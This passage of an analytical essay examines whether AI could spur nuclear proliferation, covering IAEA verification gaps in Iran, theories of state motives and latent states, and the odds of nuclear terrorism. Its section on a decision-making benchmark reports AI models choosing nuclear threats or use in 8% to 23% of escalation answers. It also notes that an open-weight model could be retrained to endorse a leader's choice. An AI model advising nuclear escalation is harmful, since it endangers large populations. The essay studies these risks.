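Before June 2025 inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Israel began bombing nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation in July, agreed new inspection procedures in September and cancelled them in November. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026, and the fighting wound down in April.

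The main worry is Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the significant quantity. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of such a stock, according to Reuters' *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). By late November 2026, the IAEA had not checked it for more than 17 months.

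Satellite images have filled only part of the gap. The IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. It also saw damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that produced heavy water. But no software can determine from pictures of a tunnel entrance whether the vehicles were moving uranium or clearing rubble. Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the tunnels, but the agency had not measured it.

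The agency also lacks basic information about Iran's equipment. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later, they still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran has, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

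In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). The agency's only inspections in Iran in the following quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

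None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material, but it has not found that Iran has done so. Iran denies seeking a weapon, although the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. National intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, but the American reward suggests that the US government still wants information from insiders.

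In Allison and Herzog's model, the ability to detect a programme only rises. In Iran, much of that ability disappeared within weeks because of a war and the government's refusal to cooperate, without any need for better concealment technology. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and other governments may become less willing to admit inspectors if they conclude that doing so exposes their plants to attack. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that limits on Iran's enrichment will not be enough without continuous, intrusive verification, but that verification is possible only if Iran lets inspectors in.

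### Why states want nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan set out three motives in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996). The most familiar is security. A state may want the bomb because it fears a rival that has nuclear weapons or could defeat it in a conventional war. Domestic politics can also drive a programme, when scientists, officers and politicians who would benefit from it win over the rest of the government. Leaders may also want a bomb because they think a modern, powerful state ought to have one. Ideas about what is respectable can also lead a state to give up the bomb.

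AI would have little direct effect on the threat a state faces from a neighbour. It might do more to help domestic supporters of a bomb, who could promise a smaller and cheaper programme that needed fewer allies inside the government. If bombs became easier to make, they might also bring less prestige.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in *Nuclear Politics* (2016), argue that a state needs both the willingness and the opportunity to build a bomb. It is willing if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably protects it against and if the bomb would improve its security enough to outweigh the drawbacks of building it. It has the opportunity if its own strength or an ally's protection would deter enemies from attacking before the bomb was ready. A weak state without an ally may therefore badly want a bomb but lack the opportunity to build one.

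Allison and Herzog cite this theory to support their view that AI could tempt more states to try. But Debs and Monteiro focus mainly on whether an enemy will attack, and cheaper engineering does not reduce the threat from an enemy's air force. AI would give a state more opportunity in their sense if AI helped hide the programme or left the enemy less time to act.

Better hiding could also backfire. A government that cannot tell whether its rival is building a bomb may attack on suspicion, as the United States did in 2003 over Iraqi programmes that no longer existed.

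### The states that could build a bomb and have not

Past cases suggest that making nuclear weapons easier to build does not by itself lead more states to try. Japan and Germany have long had the industry to build them and have not done so. The treaty members whose secret work outsiders exposed (Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria) all had weaker industries than those two.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because many of the most capable states are American allies. The United States protects them and presses them not to build a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan both worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped largely because of that pressure. A capable state might also be better at hiding its work. The record shows that protection and pressure can outweigh ability, but not that ability makes no difference.

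South Korea is a useful case because its ability to build a bomb has changed much less in recent years than its fears have. Polls regularly find that most South Koreans want their country to have its own bomb, but no recent government has decided to build one. The debate is mostly about North Korea's weapons and whether the United States would defend South Korea.

A numerical example shows how ability and motive might combine. Allison and Herzog assume about 0.05 new secret programmes a year among ten advanced states. Suppose that two of the ten face a serious threat and each has a 2% chance of starting a programme in a given year, while the other eight each have a 0.125% chance. The total is 0.05. If AI doubled the chance for the two threatened states, the total would rise to 0.09. If instead three of the other states lost faith in their allies and became as likely to start as the first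 two, the total would be about 0.11 without AI. If both changes happened and AI doubled the chance for all five states, the total would be about 0.21, roughly the fourfold increase that Allison and Herzog's model allows when greater opportunity leads to more attempts. On these invented numbers, AI alone would not produce an increase that large.

If AI made a bomb easier to build, a hedging state might even choose to wait. A government that could build one in one year instead of five can put off the decision for longer without feeling vulnerable. The danger would then be greatest in a crisis, when several such governments might decide to build at the same time and their rivals would have less time to respond.

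### Could AI give states new reasons to want a bomb?

Some analysts worry that AI will make existing nuclear weapons more vulnerable to attack. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces easier to find and destroy. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn considered in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) whether AI could add to the danger by helping to track mobile missiles.

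These arguments are mainly about states that already have nuclear weapons. If those states felt less secure, they would probably build more weapons or hide them better, which would not create a new nuclear-armed state. But an ally that relies on American protection could want its own bomb if it began to doubt that American nuclear forces would survive an attack. One reply, from Geist's *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), is that AI can also help states deceive the sensors looking for their weapons.

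AI could also widen the gap between strong and weak conventional armies, and a state that fell behind might see a bomb as the only way to catch up. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that such a state would be more willing to build a bomb but less able to, because its stronger neighbour would also be better at finding and destroying the programme. The strikes on Iran show governments in that position the danger of trying, though some may conclude that only a finished bomb would have protected Iran. AI will not always favour the stronger side, since cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a much larger army.

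### What AI models advise

Leaders may also ask AI models for advice. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios, 25 of them about whether a state should pursue nuclear weapons. They varied which country was making the decision, using countries such as Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and Iran, and asked each question five times with the possible answers in random order.

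Every model advised against pursuing nuclear weapons in 99% to 100% of its answers. The choice of country made no significant difference. The eight models differed significantly when tested together, but no two models differed significantly when compared in pairs. The models were much less consistent about how far to escalate a crisis. They gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of those prompts and, depending on the model, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers about escalation. When asked how to respond to another country's nuclear programme, every model most often chose a middle level of intervention.

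The near-unanimity is mildly reassuring, but the test was narrow. The models could choose only between pursuing proliferation and pursuing non-proliferation, so they could not recommend hedging, the option a latent state is most likely to consider. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 14 of 48 answers on proliferation and on responding to other states' programmes. The researchers did not ask human experts the same questions, so the results do not show whether the models are more cautious than leaders' current advisers.

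Even if a model's advice to leaders is not to build a bomb, engineers can still get technical help from it without mentioning one. A leader who has already decided to build a bomb can ignore the advice, or have his staff retrain an open-weight model until its advice supports his decision.

### Why most armed groups would choose something else

Bajema and Zarka give the easier availability of conventional weapons as a reason for non-state groups not to attempt anything nuclear. AI would have to change the odds enormously to outweigh that. In the earlier invented example, AI doubled a group's chance of success with a nuclear weapon from 0.00015 to 0.0003. If the same group had a 30% chance of carrying out a conventional attack, it would have to value a nuclear explosion more than 2,000 times as highly as a successful conventional attack to prefer the nuclear plot without AI. With AI, the figure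 would be 1,000. If AI also doubled the chance that the conventional attack would succeed, the figure would return to 2,000.

Most groups also have political reasons to avoid killing on that scale. A group that hopes to govern a territory needs recruits, money and some public support, and it could lose all three after a nuclear attack. Groups can also get the world's attention with conventional methods, as the hijackers of September 2001 did when they killed nearly 3,000 people.

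Islamic State, one of the most violent groups of recent decades, controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul for about three years. Hospital equipment there contained radioactive cobalt, which the group could have used to contaminate an area. It apparently never did, and instead used guns, explosives and some crude chemical weapons. This does not prove that the group chose to hold back, because its leaders may not have known what they had or how to handle it safely.

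The most likely exceptions are groups that do not depend on public support, or that believe mass death serves a religious purpose. Aum Shinrikyo, which prophesied nuclear war, was one such group. Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, said in 1998 that acquiring such weapons was a religious duty. A group like this would also need money, technical staff and several years of secrecy, and few apocalyptic groups have had all three. It would have to approach strangers to buy nuclear material, and some of them might be undercover police officers, so a failed purchase could expose the group's other plots.
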